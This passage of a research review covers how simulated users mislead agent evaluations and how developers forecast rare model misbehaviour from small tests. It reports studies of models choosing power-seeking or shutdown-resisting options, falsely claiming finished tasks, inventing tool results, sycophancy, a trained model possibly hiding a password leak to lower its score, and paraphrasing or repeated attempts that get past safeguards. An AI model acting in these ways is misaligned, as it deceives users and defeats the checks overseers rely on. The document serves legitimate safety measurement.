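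The team combined six measures of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 against each other, and the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models simulated people consistently better only in the GPT series, where the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5-turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. The index fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4 scored slightly below the older Claude 3 Haiku. Developers therefore can't assume simulated users will become more realistic as models improve.

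A high score on this index doesn't guarantee a good forecast of success rates, because most of it concerns style. The team also measured success rates directly, by sorting the tasks into five levels of difficulty and calculating

gap = Σ_b (n_b/N)·|s_b − h_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks at level b, N is the total number of tasks, and s_b and h_b are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. Groups of people differed from each other by 8.1 percentage points on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gap was also 8.1 points, although its index was only 60.3. GPT-5.1 resembled people more closely overall, yet its gap was 17.2 points. A simulator can thus sound unlike a customer and still give roughly the right success rate. But errors on individual tasks can cancel within a level, so a small gap doesn't mean that the simulator identifies which tasks will fail.

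Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring, which passes a conversation if the database ends up in the expected state. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Some of the disagreement comes from requests that company policy forbids. A correct refusal usually passes the check, but the customer doesn't get what they asked for. Someone who could predict the τ-bench score perfectly would therefore still know little about how many customers leave satisfied.

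The participants were role-playing and had no refund or flight at stake. The team also used a language model to screen out conversations in which someone role-played poorly, and a company can't screen its customers that way. The known errors in τ-bench's tasks affect this comparison less than they affect the success rates, since people and simulators attempted the same tasks.

### Easy tasks, hard tasks and different speakers

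An average success rate can hide errors in opposite directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors with GPT-4o as the agent and participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The researchers first ran each of τ-bench's retail tasks five times, with GPT-4o also playing the customer, and grouped the tasks by success rate. They then chose three tasks at each of the six possible rates, from 0% to 100%, and each participant attempted four of these 18 tasks.

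With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average was fixed at 50%, the mean of the six levels, so simulation was only about 5 points too high overall. But the errors on some groups of tasks were much larger. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. The average gap, calculated as in the previous study but over six levels, was 15.1 points.

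The way the team chose the tasks probably explains part of the error on the hardest ones. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row, and if a task is picked because the agent failed it five times, the agent will tend to do better on it when the test is repeated, even with the same simulator. This can't easily explain the error on the tasks at the 60% level. With GPT-4o as the customer, the agent's average over all retail tasks was 67.8%, so chance should, if anything, have raised the results on those tasks. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is therefore the stronger finding, although it rests on three tasks.

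The two studies are consistent, given their different mixes of tasks. Seshadri's team gave every level of difficulty equal weight, whereas Zhou's used the whole benchmark, in which fewer than half the tasks are hard for these agents. Simulators overstate success on moderate tasks, and Seshadri's team found the same on easy ones across countries, so a benchmark with mostly such tasks should show more inflation than a balanced sample. The studies also used different agents, so their errors need not be exactly the same size.

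Changing only the simulator can also raise an agent's score. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the agent and measured a success rate of 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A laboratory that upgraded its simulator between two releases could therefore report a gain of nearly 9 points without improving its agent.

The error also depends on who the users are. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The simulated average of 50% was within one point of the first group's rate and more than 10 points above the second's. Among participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A company forecasting its own success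 rate therefore needs to know how its customers speak as well as what they ask for.

Simulations can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. Seshadri's team read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people and the agent alone for 24.5%. For the failures with simulators, the figures were 40% and 49%. A developer who saw only the simulated failures would concentrate on how the agent carries out instructions and could miss how often the agent and the customer misunderstand each other.

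Better instructions to the simulator help only sometimes. When Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, the gap narrowed for the groups with the largest errors. But in a 50-task trial by Zhou and colleagues, the gap in success rates grew from 18 points to 29 when they told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration.

Each study tested only one agent with people, so they don't show whether simulators rank agents correctly. If a simulator inflated every agent's success rate by about the same amount, developers could still use it to predict which agent would do better with people, even though the rates themselves were wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents first, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks to check the ranking.

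### Medical advice for the public

A customer service agent carries out the task itself, but a person who asks for medical advice makes their own decision, so even a correct answer may not help. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten patient descriptions, named the conditions that might be responsible, and chose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

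The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, often the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full descriptions directly to the models and, in a separate experiment, had language models play the patients.

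| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Below 34.5% | Below 44.2% |
| Control group compared with people using the models | 1.76 times the odds | No significant difference |

If about a third of the people using models named a relevant condition, then the control group's odds, which were 1.76 times as high, imply that a little under half of that group did. On this measure, people did worse with a language model than with the sources they already used. The scoring rule probably exaggerates the gap between people and models, because one correct condition was enough to score, so longer lists had a better chance, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller for the choice of care, where the scoring doesn't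 have this problem.

Much of the information was lost during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below their scores when given the full description. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

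People also lost correct answers when choosing among the models' suggestions, because they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers.

Neither a standard benchmark nor simulated patients predicted these results. The models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which people using the models scored below 20%. Simulated patients did better than people and varied less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and description, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly. For the same description, how often simulated patients named a relevant condition was unrelated to how often people did, and how often the two groups chose the right care was only weakly related.

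Conversation may also change which model looks best. Command R+ scored lowest at naming conditions on its own, at 90.8%, but it mentioned a relevant condition in 73.2% of conversations, the highest share of the three models. The margins of error overlap, so this could be chance. All three models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them will also do better. The study shows that a model's score can be far from the result its users get, but it can't test a scaling trend with three models of one generation.

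### Where the medical score was lost

Some of this gap might disappear with a better benchmark. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, estimate how much by re-analysing the data from Bean and colleagues. They write the difference between performance in deployment, R_D, and on the benchmark, R_B, as

R_D − R_B = Σₐ Γₐ

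where Γₐ is the change in performance when researchers drop assumption a. They begin with the 95% that models score on doctors' complete descriptions and drop one assumption at a time.

| Condition | Relevant condition named | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' descriptions, one question | 95% | |
| Patients' own words, one question | 83% | −12 points |
| Patients' own words, full conversation | 64% | −19 points |
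| Patients' own final answers | 34% | −30 points |

The first two changes depend only on what people and models write, so a benchmark built from real conversations could capture them. The last depends on what people do with the advice, which can't be measured from conversations alone. Raman and colleagues conclude that better benchmarks could close about half of the gap. The split is approximate because the effect of dropping an assumption can depend on which others were dropped first. They also warn that the numbers may not apply elsewhere.

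Bean's simulated patients scored 60.7%, close to the 64% in the third row. They may have reproduced most of the loss in conversation but almost none in people's decisions. However, the simulated patients and real people did well and badly on different descriptions, so the similar overall scores could also be a coincidence.

Professionals can also fail to benefit from a model's help. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Abaluck and colleagues in which language models advised health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their tests and diagnoses and preferred the notes they wrote with the models' help, but they got no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. A developer who measured only the workers' opinions would have wrongly predicted better care.

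### Professionals with larger models

If people lose a fixed share of a model's benefits, they should still gain as models improve. Testing this requires randomly assigning people to models of different scales. Merali (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, did this with 300 professional translators, who completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 language models or with none. For every tenfold increase in training compute, translators worked 12.3% faster, their grades rose by 0.18 standard deviations, and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. Lower-skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

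The results were less clear for other professions. Merali (2025), in a second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to one of 13 models or to a control group without AI. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average and ranged from revising reports to analysing statistical tests. Experienced professionals graded the work, and a grade of at least 5 out of 7 doubled a participant's pay.

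Each additional year in a model's release date was associated with about 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04). METR's time horizon for agents grew far faster over much of the same period. The 8% may overstate the gain from newer models. Merali set the release date to zero for the control group, so the slope may partly reflect the difference between having a model and having none.

A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the result was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). That p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly 16% less time to 6% more. Merali still uses the estimate to divide the yearly gain between compute and algorithmic progress. Compute grew about sixfold a year, so it is credited with 4.8 percentage points of the 8.3% yearly gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and algorithmic progress is credited with the rest. The interval is wide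 enough that compute could account for all of the gain or none of it.

The quality results come closest to contradicting a scaling trend. For the analytical tasks, Merali also had the graders mark answers that the models wrote alone. Their scores rose by 0.51 points for each tenfold increase in compute, but the work of people using the models did not improve significantly (p ≈ 0.85).

| Average grade out of 7 | Weaker models | Strongest models |
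|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5.0 to 6.0 |
| Person using the model | About 4.3 | About 4.3 |

People without AI averaged 3.52. Participants improved on the weaker models' answers, but when they used the strongest models, they produced worse answers than those models would have produced alone. They did this even though an average answer from the strongest models would have earned them the bonus. Merali suggests that people aim for a fixed standard and stop when they reach it. Another possibility is that they can't recognise an answer much better than their own, which would fit how poorly people in the medical study chose among the models' suggestions.

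The trend for models alone is real, but it would wrongly forecast quality for this kind of work. The translators' grades did rise with compute, so the forecast doesn't fail for every task. Whether it is right may depend on how easily a person can see that the model's version is better.

Gains also depended on the type of task. Using any model added $1.58 a minute to earnings on analytical tasks but only $0.34 on tasks that took several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart and emailing it. Merali's participants used a text chat with almost no tools, so the second figure is weak evidence about agents that can do those steps themselves.

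Merali forecasts that language models will raise American productivity by about 20% over a decade. Merali starts with the 81.3% rise in base earnings per minute from using any model and projects that task times will fall by 8% a year for five years, which brings the gain to 175%. Merali then multiplies that gain by the share of work exposed to AI (19.9%) and labour's share of costs (57%). The forecast assumes that a trend measured over about three years of models will continue, and that tasks of under an hour represent much longer projects.

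### Model size and persuasion

In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used 24 language models of very different sizes, none newer than early 2024, to write persuasive messages on ten American political issues. They randomly assigned nearly 26,000 people to read one of these messages or to a comparison group, then measured their attitudes. Larger models were more persuasive, but the largest were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. Most of the effect of size disappeared once the team accounted for whether a message was coherent and on topic, and messages from the best models almost always were.

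This result is consistent with a scaling trend that flattens. But it concerns single messages, and a chatbot can also answer objections. In a second study from 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations with 19 models in experiments with about 77,000 participants. Larger models were more persuasive here too, but post-training for persuasion raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and changes to the prompt by up to 27%. A forecast based only on model size would miss these two factors, which mattered more and which a company can change without training a larger model.

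In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Diminishing returns to size hadn't kept AI below the level of human experts. But this comparison doesn't measure the effect of scale, because AI's advantage could come from post-training, instructions or the ability to produce many arguments quickly.

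### Novices in a laboratory and experienced programmers

Trials of misuse and of skilled work often compare people who have AI with people who don't, and they include too few participants to compare one model with another. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most demanding of these trials, held in a biology laboratory in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use the internet with or without the language models of the time. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that modelled part of the work of producing a virus. Among those with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

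These percentages correspond to about four and five people, a difference too small to show that language models made novices perform worse. The trial had a good chance of detecting a benefit on this measure only if language models raised the percentage to somewhere above 20%. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that language models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a loss of about a quarter and more than a doubling. The trial is evidence against a very large benefit from mid-2025 models, but it doesn't contradict rising scores on biology benchmarks or show how much a 2026 model would help.

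In METR's trial with programmers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who knew their software projects well and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

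A company looking only at benchmark scores would have wrongly predicted the direction of AI's effect on these developers. But the trial compared AI with no AI at a single point in time, so it can't show whether the effect was improving from one model to the next. The setting was also unusually hard for an assistant to help in, because maintainers like these already work much faster on their own code than outsiders do.

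METR began a follow-up with newer tools later in 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more). For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more). The change is in the direction expected from rising capability, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and others held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, so the experiment probably missed some of the largest gains. Company records of coding output avoid this problem, but they don't come from randomized experiments.

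Similar difficulties affect other trials. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such trials. Models may change during a study, people become more skilled at using them, and a control group without AI becomes harder to maintain as AI spreads into ordinary software. A result that is sound for the people and model in the trial can therefore be out of date by the time anyone uses it to make a decision.

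These studies are also limited by their size. The median study the interviewees discussed had 110 participants. A trial with 55 people in each of two groups and a success rate near 50% has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Few people would expect one model generation to change users' success rate by that much, so most trials of this size could miss a real scaling trend.

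## Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Trials with a hundred or so people are far too small to reveal a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations. Automated tests are larger, but they can still miss failures that will happen many times in deployment, even when the test and deployment queries come from the same source. A scaling law over the number of queries, fitted to one finished model, is meant to forecast such failures.

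A test without failures doesn't show that failures are very rare. If a model falsely claimed to have finished a task in 0.3% of conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations would still have a 5% chance of containing no false claims. A million conversations would contain about 3,000 false claims.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures in deployment by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate on a test. This first approximation assumes that queries are independent and conditions stay fixed. It is also unhelpful when the test produces no failures, because the estimate is then zero. To forecast a failure they have never seen, developers need to know how close each test query came to producing one.

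### Elicitation probability

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a single sampled answer to it shows a given behaviour. A test that samples one answer per query will usually miss the behaviour whether p is 0.01 or 0.00001, but the behaviour is a thousand times more likely in the first case.

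Testing one answer per request can miss harmful behaviour that appears when a model answers the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 1.6% and 63.9%, so the two models would have looked equally safe in a test with one answer per request.

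### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast how high they will go in a larger deployment. They first convert each p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

using natural logarithms. The score rises with p, from −1.93 at p = 0.001 to −1.53 at p = 0.01 and 0.37 at p = 0.5. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that, among the highest scores,

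log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The team fits this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Now let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. By definition S(Q(n)) = 1/n, so −log n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The paper prints this formula with log n − b in place of log n + b, which appears to be a sign error. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the version with the plus sign. Converting the score back into a probability gives

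−log p = e^(b/a)·n^(1/a)

This is a power law in the number of queries, and every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives the reason to expect a straight line. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of many samples tends towards one of three forms. With one of them, the Gumbel distribution, log S is nearly straight for high scores. Jones and colleagues argue that this form should apply to language models by analogy with the scaling law for loss, comparing drawing more queries to training for longer. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but whether the line is straight for a particular model and behaviour has to be measured.

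Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries for false claims of finishing a task. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.001, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.01. The corresponding values of −log p are 6.91 and 4.61, so a tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by 2/3. If that ratio holds, −log p is 3.07 at 10,000 queries and 2.05 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.05 and 0.13.

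The same numbers confirm the sign error. The line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −15.58. With those values, the printed formula gives p = 0.97 for the one-in-100 query, which the developer measured at 0.001. The published forecasts were far more accurate than that, so the error is probably only in the printed equation.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

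- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. The forecast is the probability that corresponds to Q(n).
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. In the example, about one query in 51,000 would produce a false claim more than 10% of the time, and about one in 47 million would do so more than half the time.
- Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once. It equals 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

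Unlike any of these, the deployed rate is the average of p over all queries. Multiplying it by n gives the expected number of failures. The table continues the example and includes only false claims from the riskiest 1% of queries.

| Queries | Worst-query risk | Expected false claims | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 39% |
| 100,000 | 0.13 | 5 | 99% |
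| 1,000,000 | 0.26 | 50 | Almost 100% |

A developer who collected one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries would probably see no false claims from this group. Across 100,000 queries, at least one false claim is almost certain, even though the query most likely to produce one would still usually get an honest answer.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check their forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics in chemistry and biology. They then measured the probability that Anthropic's models would answer with a particular sentence containing harmful information. They used 900 queries to forecast the worst-query risk for 90,000 queries, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

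Across all the test and deployment sizes tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The mean error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a typical error of about 50×. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have had a typical error of more than 2,000×, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten.

The comparison method, a log-normal baseline, fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten. Its mean logarithmic error was 2.4, or a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimating is usually the more dangerous mistake for a developer deciding whether to release a model, so the straight line has an advantage, but its forecasts are still too low about a third of the time and need a safety margin.

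The team also forecast whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose misaligned actions, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown. Each query was a question with two options, and the team varied the system prompt to assign the model different kinds of work.

| Forecast | Mean log error, straight line | Mean log error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful information: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
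| Harmful information: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 0.06 is a factor of only 1.15, but many of these probabilities were already high and had little room to rise. On questions where no system prompt in the test had raised the probability of the misaligned choice above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When the team combined results over groups of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. Multiple-choice answers are also weak evidence of what an agent would do with tools.

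Another experiment tested whether the method could predict which of two models would write the more dangerous query within a fixed budget, which could buy many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common answer. Accuracy rose to 79% when the two outcomes differed by more than a factor of 100. The method can therefore identify large differences in risk, but it is much less useful for close comparisons.

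### Measuring the behaviour itself

Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence, because the team could calculate it without sampling answers. A model can give the same information in many other words, so the behaviour may be far more likely than the exact sentence. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. For deployments of at most 10,000 queries, their forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean logarithmic error of 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test.

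Sampling is expensive when p is small. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample answers from this altered model, and correct for the alteration:

p ≈ (1/k)·Σ hᵢ·(tᵢ/uᵢ)

Here k is the number of answers, hᵢ is 1 if answer i shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and tᵢ and uᵢ are the probabilities that the original and altered models would give that answer. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model show the behaviour, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those 100. The estimate is then 100 × (1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably produce none that show the behaviour.

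The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and for made-up facts, although the team tested only 20 leading questions for each. It needs access to the model's parameters, so outside researchers can't use it on most commercial models.

These estimates also showed that p depends heavily on wording. When another model paraphrased each harmful request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. In a check on 100 requests, with 100 attempts at each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimated risk. An elicitation probability therefore describes one exact wording, and a test that words each request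 only one way will miss much of the variation in how real users phrase it.

Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to accurately predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But they divided the paraphrases at random, so nearly every request had versions in both groups. The result supports forecasts for new wordings of familiar requests more than forecasts for new requests. Their calculation also used the observed distribution instead of a fitted line, so it could not predict a query riskier than any in the test.

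### When the highest scores do not continue the line

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute part of the error in the straight-line forecast to chance, because ten scores determine the whole line. The usual way of assigning ranks to those scores also makes the line slightly too steep on average, which pushes forecasts upwards. This may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated risk more often than they underestimated it.

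Other errors depend on the model. The forecast will be too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line as queries get rarer, and too high if they level off. It can also miss an entire kind of query. Suppose one request in 50,000 involves a file that fails to save without an error message, and the model falsely claims success on 90% of these. A test of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 should include about two. The line from the earlier example would forecast a worst-query risk of 0.13, but the true figure would probably be 0.9. Better curve-fitting can't fix this, because the test contains no information about such requests.

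Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and measured how likely each of 11 models was to begin its answer with an offensive word. The models had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. Forecasts were too low for all 11, even though the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast for 2,050 prompts based on a test of 250 was too low by a factor of about 60.

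This is the most serious published evidence against relying on the method's tendency to overestimate. It covers one collection and one narrow behaviour, so it doesn't show that forecasts for other behaviours will be too low. But it shows that a method can overestimate risk with queries written by a model and underestimate it with queries written by people.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret, and this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the WildChat prompts, a gentler version that barely changed the model cut the error by a factor of 3.2. The training needs many more scored queries than the eventual test does, and they tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters. They also warn that a model might learn to lower its score without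 becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its answer. When they checked for this in 8,064 longer answers from a larger version of the model, the original had leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

### Repeated attempts at the same query

Jones and colleagues ask what happens when people send more queries. A related group of laws describes what happens when they make more attempts at each query in a fixed set. If attempts are independent, a query with elicitation probability p produces the behaviour at least once in k attempts with probability

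1 − (1 − p)^k

For one query, the chance of never seeing the behaviour shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing the behaviour, the chance of never seeing it is 35% after 10 attempts and about 0.003% after 100. But earlier studies that averaged over many queries found that the chance shrinks much more slowly, following a power law, both for solving mathematics problems and for getting round safeguards.

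Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to how p varies across queries. As attempts accumulate, the queries that have not yet produced the behaviour are increasingly those with a tiny p. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of not seeing the behaviour in k attempts would be 1/(k + 1), or 9% for 10 attempts and 1% for 100. More generally, the average follows a power law if the distribution of p follows one near zero. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result.

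This explanation also implies that the law will fail when no group of prompts is especially resistant. That was the case for one Llama model, where every prompt eventually got past the safeguards and the average success rate rose faster than a power law. A developer therefore can't assume that a law fitted to one model will apply to another without checking the spread of p.

Fitting a line to the first few attempts can mislead even when a power law eventually holds. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the hardest queries may determine the trend only after many attempts. They instead estimate the whole distribution of p from the number of successes on each query, and take more of their samples from the hardest queries. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the older methods when checked against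 10,000 samples per query.

### When users change what they ask

All these forecasts assume that the future resembles the sample. Jones and colleagues draw the test and deployment queries from one distribution and leave changes in that distribution to later work. Their largest deployments had at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test, and for most measures they had 100,000 queries or fewer. They expect the same line to continue to billions of queries, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

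A small change in the queries can greatly affect rare behaviour. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be very similar by standard overall measures and still have arbitrarily different extremes once n is large enough. When they took the test prompts in the password experiment from the mildest group and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

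Users can cause such a change by copying each other. Suppose the worst of 100,000 queries, which elicits a false claim with probability 0.13, becomes a popular template and grows to one query in every 1,000. It would then add about 13 false claims per 100,000 queries, compared with five from the riskiest 1% before, even though the model and its elicitation probabilities stayed the same. The rate would fall if users instead learned to avoid such requests or to ask for proof that the task is finished.

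People who want a forbidden answer adapt more deliberately. Someone who sent the query with p = 0.13 five times would have a 50% chance of getting the behaviour at least once. But they would probably reword the query after each refusal, and paraphrasing alone can raise p by orders of magnitude. Kazdan and colleagues exclude this case because their method assumes that p is constant and attempts are independent. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who don't adapt, so their accuracy figures don't apply to people who do.

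Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. These queries would include many of the requests and wordings that test designers overlook, and updating would catch gradual changes in what people ask. Neither step would show in advance what people will ask once a new model can do things its predecessor couldn't.

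## Replaying real conversations with an unreleased model

Deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, uses a company's record of real conversations with its current model to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The company removes the last answer from each conversation and has the new model write a replacement. Testers no longer have to guess the mix of tasks, but the forecast assumes that people will ask the new model for much the same things.

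### The method and its data

Williams and colleagues divide the procedure into five steps.

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the released model. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer to each prefix, in conditions as close to real use as possible.
3. Run an automated audit of the new answers to look for misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
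4. Add anything new to the list of tracked behaviours, fix a grading prompt for each one, and count. The share of answers that show a behaviour is the forecast of its rate.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The team replays only one answer per conversation, and the earlier answers come from the old model. The method therefore can't show a problem that builds up over several of the new model's answers, or how users react to it. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

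The 1.3 million conversations include about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and about 700,000 from two weeks of GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The team used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI staff, and any conversation with an attached file, as well as all use of ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, and the coding agent Codex. The resulting rates therefore describe ordinary chat and leave out much professional and agentic use.

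The team tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are types of harmful answers, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence, and most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

### Three predictions registered in advance

The team publicly registered its forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before any of its members looked at the outcomes. A manager deciding in March whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the earlier forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

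The first hypothesis was that simulation would be more accurate than the previous-rate baseline, which forecasts that each behaviour will be as common in the next model as in the last one. The second was that simulation would be more accurate than forecasts from difficult prompts, real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already uses these prompts in release decisions. To convert a model's score on them into a rate, the team fitted a separate straight line for each of nine behaviours, using the logarithms of three earlier models' scores and observed rates.

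| Hypothesis | March forecasts | April forecasts | After corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the previous-rate baseline | p = 0.64 | p = 0.20 | p = 0.66 |
| Better than difficult prompts | p = 0.13 | p = 0.006 | p = 0.047 |

The last column corrects two errors that the team found after seeing the outcomes. The team had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the previous-rate baseline look worse than it was. It had also miscalculated the forecasts from difficult prompts. Both corrections weakened the case for simulation. Because the corrections came after the outcomes were known, Williams and colleagues say the p-value of 0.047 should not count as confirmation.

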